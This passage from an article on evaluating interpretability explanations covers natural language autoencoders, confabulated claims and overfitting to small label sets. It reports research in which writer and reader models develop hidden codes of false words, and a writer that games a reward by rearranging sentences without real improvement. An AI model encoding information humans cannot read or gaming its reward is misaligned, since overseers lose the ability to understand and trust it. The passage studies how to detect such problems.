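Researchers can also fit the feature to the explanation. In one experiment, OpenAI held the simulator's predictions fixed and adjusted a direction in activation space to correlate better with them. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons in the same layer. These directions may be easier to explain, but the score doesn't show that the model uses them.

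### Explainers and scorers trained together

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that the explainer and the simulator should be different models. Otherwise an explanation could score highly even if it is in a code humans can't read, or if the explainer and simulator share a mistake about a concept. Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) have this risk by design, because their writer and reader are trained together.

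Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small models that read templated stories and marketplace scenes. For example, the writer might always write "mirror" when the story contains a lamp, and a reader that has learned the same code can reconstruct the activation well from the false word. Dingeto detected this by changing one claim at a time to see whether the reconstruction got worse, then checking whether the claim was true. All five standard training runs produced false claims that the reconstruction depended on.

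Testing with an independently trained reader exposed the codes. In the parts of the template that carried them, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained as important as before.

The paraphrasing and translation tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would catch a code based on spelling or the order of points. But paraphrasing and translation preserve meaning (a mirror is still a mirror in French), so a code made of false statements could survive. Swapping in an independent reader is the better test for that kind of code. But Dingeto's models were tiny, and the codes may not appear in NLAs as large as Anthropic's.

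Dingeto tested a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and found that changing a specific claim made a detectable difference to the reconstruction only about 2% of the time, so the score mostly reflected the general subject of the text. The true figure is probably higher, since the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also tried rewarding the writer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but a separate claim-by-claim audit found no improvement. The writer had apparently merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

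Using several measures can reveal problems that a single training score misses. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used three judges in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The first answers questions using only the description, the second checks each claim against the source text, and the third looks for bad writing. As reconstruction improved during training, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions, but they also contained more unsupported claims and were less well written. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, over three-quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

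That figure probably overstates the number of false claims. The second judge sees only the text before the activation, so it would mark a correct report that the model plans to write "rabbit" as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who counted only verifiably false claims, saw no such increase during training.

Reconstruction scores may not distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) initialized several autoencoders differently. According to Lek and colleagues, the autoencoders reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

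Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that the reader models the whole range of activations a description could fit, instead of making one best guess. For Gemma 3 12B, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% under the usual reward, and the descriptions were about equally useful for classifying the text. All three judges were the same language model, so it would be worth having people check a sample.

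### Reusing a small set of labels

Overfitting doesn't require any training. Suppose a researcher has human labels for 56 features, as Paulo and Belrose did in the first version of their intruder study, and tries 20 metrics that have nothing to do with the labels. Each correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of features. For 56 features, that is 0.135. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is expected to be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

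expected best correlation ≈ 1.87 × 0.135 ≈ 0.25

A correlation of 0.26 would pass the usual significance test for a single metric, but the best of the 20 useless metrics would pass that test about 40% of the time.

| Useless metrics tried | Best correlation, 56 features | 105 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

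In practice, the 20 metrics would often be versions of one metric with different prompts or scorers. Their errors would be similar, so the best would lead the others by less. Researchers also report correlations far above 0.25 for good metrics, so luck alone can't explain those results. But luck can still determine which version scores highest. If 20 versions all had a true correlation of 0.70 and independent errors, the best would appear to reach about 0.81.

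A researcher who plans all 20 tests in advance can correct for the number of tests. Correcting is much harder when each new metric depends on earlier results, a problem called adaptive overfitting. If the researcher reverses whichever of the same 20 useless metrics correlate negatively with the labels and then averages all 20, the average will correlate with the labels at about 0.44 on the same 56 features. That would look significant even after a correction for 21 tests, yet the expected correlation on new features is zero. Few researchers would do this deliberately, but they do much the same thing when they fit the weights of a combined metric to the labels, or keep adjusting a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the labels.

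Dwork and colleagues studied overfitting from repeated use of a holdout set in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). In their method, the analyst can use one part of the data freely but can consult the rest, the holdout, only through an algorithm that limits what it reveals. If the algorithm confirms nearly all of the analyst's results, its answers together contain little information about the holdout, so the analyst can't learn its quirks. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a similar idea for competition leaderboards, which would announce a new score only if it beat the previous best by a set margin.

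These methods need more data than most interpretability studies have. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. Even an algorithm that releases its answers carefully can't make a correlation measured on 56 features more precise.

### Hidden test sets, fresh labels and preregistration

Keeping the labels secret prevents people from fitting a metric to them directly. It also keeps the labels out of language models' training data, which already include several published circuit analyses. Chen couldn't rule out that Jev had trained on OpenAI's neuron data, which have been public since 2023, but the activations for the new windows had never been published.

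Someone has to run a hidden test set, though, and every score reveals a little information about the set. Hiding the labels also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Angdembay and colleagues found the swapped codes in FaithCoT-Bench only because they could inspect the labels. A reasonable compromise would be to publish part of the labelled set for inspection and keep the rest for a small number of final tests.

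Fresh labels are the most direct remedy, and they can be cheap. Crowd labels cost $2.16 per neuron in *Beyond Top Activations*, so labelling 56 new features at that rate would cost about $120. Tracing a circuit by hand takes experts far longer. New raters may be stricter or more lenient than the old ones, so they should label some of the original features too. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower correlation came from overfitting or from the change of raters. The original scores also need to be repeatable, or the correlation could change depending on which passages were sampled.

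A badly chosen preregistered rule can give a misleading answer. Chen planned to conclude that the small trained scorer relied on shortcuts if it kept at least half its score when the explanation was blank. It kept only 12%, so by that rule it did not rely on shortcuts. But its training data had included no blank explanations, so the blanks probably disrupted its scoring. A version trained without explanations was the fairer comparison, and it kept 83% of the score. Chen reported both results and labelled the unplanned analyses.

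Preregistration also can't prevent overfitting across a whole field. If 20 teams each preregister one useless metric and test it on the same 56 features, the best will still correlate with the human labels at about 0.25, and it is the most likely to be published.
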